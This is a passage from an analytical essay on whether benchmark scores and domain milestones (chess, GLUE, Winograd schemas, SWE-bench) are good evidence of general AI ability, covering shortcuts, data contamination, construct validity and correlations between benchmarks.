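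This evidence does not settle the question for systems like OpenCog, because a small language model is a complete system, whereas a half-built OpenCog lacks whole parts. Goertzel and Wigmore also extended their idea to systems with no separate parts, but that extension looks wrong for language models. A more direct test would be to remove components from a finished general system one at a time and see how quickly its scores fell.

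Schaeffer's point about scoring also suggests that testers could detect some progress even if the hypothesis were true. In the example with a multiplier of 0.3, a system with six components would answer about 8 of 1,000 questions correctly, one with seven would answer 27, and one with eight would answer 90. These scores are all low, but they more than triple with each added component. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing would get about 250 questions right and hide these differences.

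### The AGI roadmap

Goertzel still helped with an attempt to measure partial progress. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with eleven others, came out of a 2009 workshop and appeared in AI Magazine in spring 2012. It arranges its scenarios on a map of child development. One axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's perception and movement to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn through other people and their culture. The map includes all four of the practical tests, along with a preschool and a high school class.

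The roadmap makes the coffee test much more demanding. A robot has to knock at a stranger's door, explain itself, find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The authors think that a 10-year-old with a week's practice could do this in the vast majority of homes. They consider the test extremely difficult to cheat, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. Goertzel was one of these authors, although he and Wigmore had listed the coffee test among those that many researchers expected someone to game.

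To measure progress, the paper lists 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning and social interaction, and requires the tasks in each scenario to cover them all. One preschool task tests whether an agent understands other people's beliefs: Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, and the agent has to say where Sam thinks it is. The paper suggests that doing well in 25% of the areas, across several scenarios, would be interesting progress, 50% would be very substantial progress, and 90% would mean the system was almost at AGI. These percentages are meant as a rough guide, not a rigorous measure.

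This scale works if a system becomes competent in a few areas at a time, as language models did, but not if cognitive synergy is as strong as in the ten-component example. With a multiplier of 0.3, a system with nine of its ten components would score 30% on every task. It would not do well in any of the 14 areas, so it would get no credit for being nearly finished.

The authors were more worried about the opposite error, that developers could pass a long list of tasks with what they call a "big switch statement", a collection of specialised programs and a simple mechanism for choosing between them. They point out that many of the tasks test learning, so even those programs would have to learn a great deal. They also recommend fairly broad tasks in settings that nobody has specified in advance, such as an arbitrary textbook.

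The roadmap's most useful idea for testing half-built systems is to let something else stand in for the missing parts. In the high school scenario, an agent attends a real class through a virtual classroom on a screen. If the agent can't recognise speech or gestures, hidden staff can do so for it without the students knowing. The authors wanted to let research groups work on one part of the problem without waiting for the others, but stand-ins would also prevent one missing component from lowering every score. They work better for perception than for reasoning, because a person who did the agent's reasoning would be taking the test for it. Success with stand-ins also wouldn't show that the developers could build the missing parts. The roadmap quotes a warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not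 extend to the rest.

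## How domain benchmarks are passed without general ability

### Chess

Chess was the best-known milestone in AI for decades. People need years of study and practice to become good at it, so many early researchers expected that a machine would need something like thought to play well. The rules were also easy to program, and ratings made progress easy to follow. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that chess became a fixture of the Cold War and a stand-in for national technological achievement.

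Chess programs eventually beat the best human players by combining search with position evaluation. A program considers each of its legal moves, each reply, each answer to those replies, and so on to some depth. It scores each position it reaches, for example by counting the pieces and adjusting for the safety of the king. It then works backwards, assuming that it will always pick the highest score available and its opponent the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies worth +3 and −5, while another allows replies worth +1 and 0. The program chooses the second move, which guarantees it at least 0, because a good opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −5.

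A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each player, produces about 1.5 million positions. A program can skip most of them. Once it has found a move that guarantees a score of 0, it can reject another move as soon as it finds one reply that leads to −5, without examining the other replies. If it examines moves in the best possible order, it needs to evaluate only about 2,450 of the 1.5 million positions. IBM's Deep Blue combined this kind of search with purpose-built chips that examined about 200 million positions a second, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

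Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess at the highest level with almost none of the abilities that people use to learn it. Its search method would have worked in other games where both players see the whole board, but its chips and its way of evaluating positions worked only for chess. AlphaZero later played even better by learning through self-play, a method it also used to master Go and shogi. A chess rating alone doesn't show whether a program was built only for chess or uses a method that also works for other games.

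### Language understanding

Language looked like a safer milestone, because people use it to talk about everything. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced the General Language Understanding Evaluation, nine English tasks with a single average score. Several tasks had little training data, so the researchers expected systems built separately for each task to fall behind systems that shared knowledge across all nine.

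In one task, a system reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second. In one item, the first statement is a news report that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the second is that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The correct answer is that the second doesn't follow, because although he did have an accident, a reader can't learn that from the report.

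The average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at its launch to 83.9 by May 2019. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated human performance at 87.1, and by early July the best system had reached 88.4. But the people were non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, while the largest GLUE task supplied about 393,000 training examples. Nangia and Bowman also trained BERT, a leading language model of the time, on small amounts of data and concluded that learning such tasks from few examples was still a challenge. As with LeCun's teenage driver, the count of 20 leaves out a lifetime of experience, in this case with language.

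GLUE's designers and several colleagues had already prepared a harder replacement, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). It kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added others, including questions about cause and effect. One item gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and two possible causes, that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. The designers expected the remaining gaps between machines and people on the two old tasks to be hard to close. In January 2021, less than two years later, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

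SuperGLUE's human score was a rough estimate. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the benchmark's creators tested people on 100 random items per task and took the majority vote of five crowd workers. If people answer 90% of items correctly, a sample of 100 has a standard error of three percentage points, so a model's lead of one or two points on one task is weak evidence that it outperforms people.

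SuperGLUE also included a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque had proposed in 2011 as a better test of understanding than Turing's imitation game. A typical item gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and the question "What is too large?" Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The tester picks one sentence of each pair at random, so a system that ignores the changed word, for example by always choosing the nearest noun, is right only half the time. Levesque also banned pairs that simple word association could solve, such as one about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going "fast" or "slow".

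*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces how quickly scores rose. In a 2016 competition, the best of six systems got 58% on 60 pronoun problems similar to those in the standard set of 273 sentences. On the standard set, one system reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November. People score about 95%, so the best system still made about twice as many errors as people do.

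### Shortcuts in the data

A system can score well by relying on patterns that happen to predict the right answers in a dataset. GLUE came with a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, which experts wrote to test particular linguistic skills. One tests whether a system recognizes that "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply "I have never seen a hummingbird", though the reverse holds. On a scale where 0 means uninformed guessing and 1 means a perfect score, people averaged 0.80 on the diagnostic set and the best systems only 0.42. That same summer, the best systems passed the human score on GLUE's main tasks.

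In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems trained on MNLI, the largest GLUE task, took a shortcut by assuming that a statement implies any other statement made from the same words. "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" does imply "Tourists helped the lawyer", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that supported the assumption and only 261 that contradicted it. A system could keep the assumption and still get 133 of those 261 right by learning a separate rule about the word "not".

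Their test, HANS, covers three versions of the shortcut:

- Lexical overlap, where the second statement uses only words from the first.
- Subsequence, where it repeats a continuous run of words, as in "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- Constituent, where it repeats a complete grammatical unit, as in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

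Each version has five templates in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples generated from each template. Every sentence uses simple vocabulary and was checked for plausibility, so a system couldn't find the answer by noticing that a sentence was implausible, such as one in which a book reads a student.

McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older systems, all of which had scored well on MNLI. The systems were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it didn't, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on sentences that swapped the subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer. Reporting only the average of both halves would have made the systems look as if they were guessing.

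BERT may still have been able to learn the difference. Other experiments had found that it could match verbs to their subjects, which requires some knowledge of grammar. McCoy and colleagues blamed much of the failure on the training data, and performance improved when they added HANS-like examples to it. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports that a training method designed to make systems attend to word order substantially improved their results on cases where the shortcut fails, but lowered their accuracy on some cases where it works.

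The 2019 HANS scores therefore show how a high score on MNLI could mislead, not how well current language models understand grammar. But *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) finds that benchmarks for large language models still allow shortcuts, because simple features can predict the answers. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues.

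Levesque's ban on word association did not keep every shortcut out of the Winograd schemas either. A later check found that simple associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one of them, the association is that people repair roofs more often than trees. But a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average only about 57%, so these associations can't explain a score of 90%.

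### Test items seen in training

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model can then recall an answer that a person would have to work out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that this contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. It gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind.

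Programming is a more recent case. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the problem and the unfixed code, then writes a fix that has to pass tests it can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, and AI developers widely used it to show how well their models could program. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

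The company audited 138 problems that o3, one of its models, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. In one case, they required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
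- The other 5.1% had a mixture of faults.

These percentages apply to the 138 problems that were difficult for o3, not to all 500 in the benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge could solve none of them, it could score at most about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the version of the software in which the parameter had appeared, which it had apparently learned in training. To look for more cases like this, OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original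 fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by 6 percentage points over the previous six months. A gain of that size was no longer good evidence of better programming, though this doesn't prove that memory caused it. Scores could be too low because the faulty tests rejected correct work, or too high because familiarity with the answers let models pass.

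OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reported that the benchmark's top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, sound tasks can account for at most about 70 percentage points of the top score, so the top-scoring model must have passed some broken ones. It may have guessed unstated requirements, remembered them, or submitted incomplete work that weak tests accepted. These scores are therefore a poor measure of programming ability, though that doesn't mean the models are bad at programming.

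### Optimising for the test

Developers can also raise a score by adapting a system to the kind of question a benchmark contains, even if the system has never seen the actual questions. Most entrants in the 2016 Winograd competition gave their programs the specific knowledge that the published examples required, and the programs did no better than chance on new ones. The systems that later scored above 90% were language models that developers had trained further on similar problems. Kocijan and colleagues see no point in such training, because the challenge was meant for programs that already claimed to work out what pronouns refer to. Training on thousands of similar sentences may make a system good at those sentences and little else.

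A program can pass a benchmark without general ability even if nobody trained it on the test's format. Researchers keep the methods that raise a popular benchmark's score and drop those that don't, and Bean and colleagues note that over time this selection can fit methods to the benchmark much as training would. Programs can also score well by chance. Critics of the Winograd challenge pointed out that if ten programs guess at random on the 273 sentences, the chance that the best of them scores above 55% is more than one in three. With 100 programs the chance is about 99%, and anyone who sees only the best result will think that program has learned something.

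Commercial pressure makes benchmark scores even less reliable as evidence of general ability. Raji and colleagues mention that the Chinese technology company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, to improve its marketing claims.

### Tasks that are easier than the ability they stand for

Deep Blue beat Kasparov fairly, without exploiting faulty data or memorising his moves, but chess turned out to require much less general ability than its admirers had thought. Better test items can remove shortcuts and secret ones can prevent contamination, but neither helps when a machine can do the whole task by a method of its own that doesn't require general ability.

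Several researchers predicted that systems would pass the Winograd challenge without general ability. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who created most of the published schemas, that the challenge would lead to "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. He thought Winograd's sentence was a great example, but only one type among thousands. Ed Hovy expected that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his system reached 72.5%.

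Davis and his co-authors now agree with the critics that solving Winograd schemas doesn't show that a system has common sense, let alone intelligence. They had believed that a system with the knowledge to solve the schemas would know much more and be able to learn the rest. Their admission carries weight because Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped to develop the challenge. But part of their evidence is that the language models, robots and speech recognisers of 2022 made absurd mistakes, which is weak evidence about later systems. It's also unclear how much of the systems' success came without common sense. A model that has read millions of sentences about things that don't fit into other things may know something about size, even if it acquired that knowledge in a way Levesque didn't expect.

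### Construct validity

All four problems are failures of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability its designers claim. Raji and colleagues go further and argue that no dataset can measure a general capability such as "language understanding". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* children's book. The museum supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world, but it has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

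Their argument has three main parts. First, the choice of tasks is arbitrary. GLUE's designers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and rejected many for practical reasons such as licensing. The final set did not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, and largely left out how context changes what people mean. Second, every dataset comes from a particular place and time. GLUE tests only English, and 45% of the images in one version of ImageNet came from the United States. Third, a system can learn most of English grammar and reuse it everywhere, but understanding language also draws on knowledge of the world, which no list of facts can ever cover completely.

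Raji and colleagues explicitly exclude AGI and discuss only claims about a single capability, such as vision or language. If their criticism is right, it applies even more strongly to claims about AGI.

The argument's weak point is its inference that a benchmark cannot measure general ability because it is finite. A poll of a thousand people can represent a country of millions if the pollster chooses them well, which is possible because everyone agrees who the voters are. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that counts as understanding language, so researchers cannot draw a fair sample from it. The argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of how researchers choose tasks than as a proof that no finite test could support a general conclusion.

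Bean and colleagues provide evidence about how researchers choose benchmark tasks. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined set of possible tasks | 17.1% |
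| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Chose all their items because the data was easy to obtain | 12.3% |

In the review, almost half of the definitions were contested, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The exact figures should be read with some caution, because the reviewers agreed only moderately and the review left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review.

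A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never showed that it was, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it uses this review to conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, and object mainly when people treat it as a test of general logical reasoning.

A direct way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same ability agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tests 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compares how each benchmark ranks them. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. One well-known measure of social bias even ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other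 tests of bias. These labels are a poor guide to what a benchmark measures. However, agreement between benchmarks with different labels could also support the view that a score in one domain is evidence about the others.

### What a pass or a failure is still worth

The benchmarks can still be valuable even if all of these criticisms are right, because a false pass may draw attention to a useful method. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that BERT first proved its worth on GLUE and that the rise of deep learning depended on ImageNet. In 2019, a high GLUE score exaggerated how well a system understood English, but it drew attention to the method used for BERT and its rivals, which was to train a model on large amounts of text and then adapt it to each task. That method later produced much broader systems.

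Chess is a less encouraging precedent. According to Raji and colleagues, it led AI researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on deep search because that improved play, and to neglect other problems and approaches. Researchers couldn't tell from the scores alone that the methods behind GLUE would spread further than those behind chess; they had to try them on other tasks. GLUE made that a little easier than chess did because it required a system to handle nine tasks instead of one.

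Failing an easy test can also be informative, even when passing it is not. Kocijan and colleagues defend small benchmarks on this ground. They estimate that if a system gets only 50 of 100 Winograd sentences right, the chance that its true accuracy is a human-like 95% is about one in 10^36. A hundred sentences are therefore enough to show that a system can't match pronouns to nouns, though far too few to cover common sense.

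Passing a test becomes weaker evidence of generality once developers learn how to prepare for it. Suppose that one in ten systems is general, and that a finished general system passes an easy test 99% of the time. If only 5% of the other systems pass at first, a pass raises the chance that a system is general from 10% to 69%. Once developers have learned to prepare and 90% of the others pass, a pass raises the chance only to 11%, while a failure still lowers it to about 1%.

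Failing an easy test is evidence that a system isn't general only if the system is finished. A general learner that is untrained or half built might pass just half the time. If 90% of specialised systems still passed, a failure would raise the chance that a system was general from 10% to 36%, because unfinished general learners would fail more often than specialised systems. A failed easy test is good evidence of what a system can't do now, but treating it as evidence against the whole approach assumes that the system is complete and has had the experience it needs.

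## Whether scores in different domains rise together

The argument against domain scores depends on systems that are good at one thing and bad at most others. Deep Blue was such a system, but people now mostly compare language models, and a model that writes better programs than its rivals usually does better on science and law exams too. If this pattern holds generally, a score in one domain is good evidence of scores in others, and a milestone in a single domain is a fair proxy for general ability. Engineers could still build a specialist that passes the milestone without general ability, and a general learner might still score low at first and have its progress missed, but both cases would be rare among the systems people test.

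### What a common factor is

Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people long ago. People with strong verbal skills also tend to have better memories and spatial skills. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means they have a perfect one.

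Suppose four models take three tests. The scores are invented.

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 95 |

The models come in the same order on every test, and the correlations between the tests are all above 0.9. One number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table. If k is −3, −1, 1 and 3 for models A, B, C and D, then the mathematics score is exactly 50 + 10k, the law score is within three points of 55 + 7k, and the reading score is within seven points of 70 + 7k. A single dimension like k that accounts for much of the variation in many tests is called a common factor. The best possible one here accounts for about 97% of the variation.

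If a mathematics specialist that scores 80, 35 and 50 replaces model D, the correlation between mathematics and law falls from 0.99 to 0.18, and between mathematics and reading from 0.97 to 0.06. The best single factor then accounts for only about 65% of the variation, and it mostly reflects law and reading. The common factor researchers find therefore depends heavily on which systems and tests they include.

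### Studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed how 29 models did on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. A standard method for choosing the number of factors pointed to three: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which means predicting the next piece of a text. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, but none accounted for more than 33%. Language modelling and reasoning correlated at only 0.22, which could easily be chance with only 29 models. Seventeen of the models came from OpenAI or Cohere, and the researchers call the statistical fit somewhat poor.

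Ilić and Gignac studied many more models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and had 591 after removing near copies. Scores on every pair of the 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73 and a range from 0.35 to 0.99. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in studies of people. Taken at face value, these results make a domain score better evidence of general ability in a language model than in a person, nearly the reverse of Mitchell's complaint about the bar exam.

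The comparison with people is not quite fair, though. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. Models also don't get tired, so they can take very long tests, which makes their scores less noisy and can raise the correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still well above the human figure.

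One of these studies found three factors, while the other found a single general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as an example of what happens when the models or tests are not diverse enough. That seems right, since Ilić and Gignac did not directly test text prediction, the ability least related to reasoning in the smaller study, and so could not have identified it as a separate factor.

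Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used a much wider range of tests, collecting public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the possible scores existed, so they estimated the rest statistically. They found a main factor that ranked the models by overall capability, and all 133 benchmarks counted towards it in the same direction. A second, weaker factor separated benchmarks by domain, with programming and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

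They also report that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in the parts of the data with no gaps. Those parts are small, which makes the figure less impressive. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, which can differ from their average along at most five dimensions, however many abilities the benchmarks measure.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions are better evidence. For each of 27 newly released models, they used five known scores and data from older models to predict the model's other scores, and half of the predictions were within 4.83 percentage points of the actual scores. Someone who knows a few of a new language model's scores can usually guess the others fairly well. But the other half of the predictions missed by more, and they warn that even a predictable benchmark can show where a particular model fails.

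If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.73 and follow a bell curve, a model that beats about 84% of the others on one test still has about a one in seven chance of scoring below average on the other. At a correlation of 0.56, the chance is one in four.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the research organisation's own collection of benchmark results. A single "general capability" component accounts for about half the variation. The next component is so weak that it may be noise. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

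Epoch offers two explanations of why one component accounts for so much of the variation in scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take separate work to improve, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

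Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, that scores rise together because developers work on many domains at once. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if general improvement raised performance in those industries anyway. This specialised training could still carry over well to other tasks.

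The difference between the two worlds matters for milestones because a developer can stop funding work in some domains. In a contingent world, a high score in mathematics has been a good sign of high scores elsewhere only because the same companies were working on everything at once. A company that put all its effort into mathematics would score high there but not elsewhere, producing a false pass. In a deep world this couldn't happen, because the work on mathematics would raise the company's other scores too.

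Comparing models released years apart also inflates the correlations. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age, even though height doesn't measure vocabulary. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks give, falling only to 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming. It warns that the wide range of release dates raises these figures. A model from 2025 will outscore a model from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks that include both will usually rank them in the same order. Benchmarks may disagree more about models released within a few months of each other.

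This inflated correlation still has some use for forecasters, who want to know whether systems that reach a milestone in mathematics will also be better at other things. Since 2019, they have been. But the correlation across six years doesn't help much in judging which of two rival models is more general.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension describes most benchmark scores, it should be possible to put every model on a single scale. Epoch does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI draws the relationship between them as an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

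expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%.

If s is 0.2, for example, a model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and 12% on one with a difficulty of 160. A model with a capability of 130 should score 12% on the easier benchmark and almost nothing on the harder one. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests, and can keep extending the scale after old benchmarks become too easy.

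The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it scores only models with at least four benchmark results. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks AI systems could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Other models have gained only six points a year. In an analysis going back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimates that the rate was about eight points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, though the early estimates are very uncertain. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that, among newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable on the index.

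A straight line on this chart doesn't mean that general ability is growing at a constant rate, because the assumptions of the statistical model determine the size of each step on the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. It is safer to read the index as a ranking that also gives some information about whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

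There is also some evidence against using a single scale. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fitted a similar kind of statistical model to results from 102 language models and found that a separate scale for each benchmark worked better than one scale for all of them. The goal was to track models during training, though, which requires more precision than a general ranking does.

Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. That is an advantage in a measure of generality, because such a model would falsely pass a test based on a single benchmark in its field. But the index is still built from skill levels, so it can miss progress in the same way the individual benchmarks do.

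### Equal preparation before the test

A language model can outscore an equally able one on a benchmark if its developers included more training material resembling the benchmark's tasks, just as a student who has practised on old exam papers will usually beat an equally able student who has seen none. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". They consider contamination malpractice, but not training on the test task.

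Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that one family of models may appear better than another because it was better prepared for the tests. To remove this advantage, they trained every model on the same relevant data before testing it. Sudden jumps in ability then largely vanished, including some that all-or-nothing scoring could not explain. This is a second challenge to Wei's report of abilities that appear suddenly in larger models, and it further weakens the evidence for a sharp threshold in language models.

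Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, used the same idea to test whether different benchmarks rank models similarly. They studied 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks in areas such as language understanding, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they gave every model the same extra training, on up to 50,000 examples, and then tested it on questions it had not seen. This produced 1,464 separately trained models.

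They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ. For two benchmarks, τ is the share of model pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | Without equal preparation | With equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
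| Average τ between NQ-Open, a question-answering test, and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation that the first component accounts for | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for models from the Qwen family only | 74% | 93% |

If there are no ties, an average τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 24% of pairs of models in opposite orders, on average. At 0.76, they do so for 12%. The share therefore fell by about half once the models had the same preparation, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

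Critics of domain scores can point out that the published score is unadjusted, so it partly reflects how well the developer prepared the model. Two mathematics benchmarks agreed with each other hardly better than mathematics agreed with language understanding, so even someone who cares only about mathematics should be wary of a single score. Defenders can reply that the common factor became stronger when preparation was equal, whereas it should have weakened if it had come only from developers who prepared their models for everything.

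This is the best evidence for Epoch's deep world, at least for small models. Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the 175 billion GPT-3 had in 2020. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the team dropped six others because of problems during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Dropping them may have made the agreement look somewhat better. The method is also hard to apply to the models companies use to announce milestones, because some companies don't easily let outsiders train their models and many benchmarks no longer come with training data.

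*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to familiarise a model with a task without a training set. The method made model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much more similar.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems who worked on both of the earlier papers, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Zhang and colleagues in his group propose a modest fix, which is to make equal preparation a default part of benchmarking, alongside ordinary tests that show what a model can do as it is.

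### Why language was a special case

Epoch AI recalls that models trained to predict fairly unselected web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Someone who applied the argument against domain scores in 2019 would probably have dismissed progress in text prediction, because guessing the next word is a narrow task and, by that argument, a system optimised for it should have been a specialist.

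GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the turning point. OpenAI trained it to predict text, and it could then do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it. Suppose a prompt lists three customer complaints, each followed by the name of the department that should handle it, and ends with a fourth complaint. The most likely continuation is the right department, so a good enough predictor will supply it. Unlike BERT, GPT-3 doesn't have to be retrained for the task, so its parameters stay the same.

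This is some ability to acquire skill, which, according to the argument, a narrow objective need not produce. It probably emerged because the data was broad, even though the objective was narrow. People write about chess, medicine, cooking and their quarrels with their neighbours, and predicting all of it well requires some grasp of each subject. A chess program, by contrast, can predict the best move in every position without learning anything that would help it with a recipe.

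Zhang and colleagues tested how closely models' ability to predict text tracks their other abilities. They measured prediction by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. They used articles and discussions from 2025, after all the models had been released, so that no model had seen the text before. For models trained only to predict text, the ranking by perplexity matched the rankings on other tasks after equal preparation, with an average τ of 0.78, about as closely as the other benchmarks matched each other.

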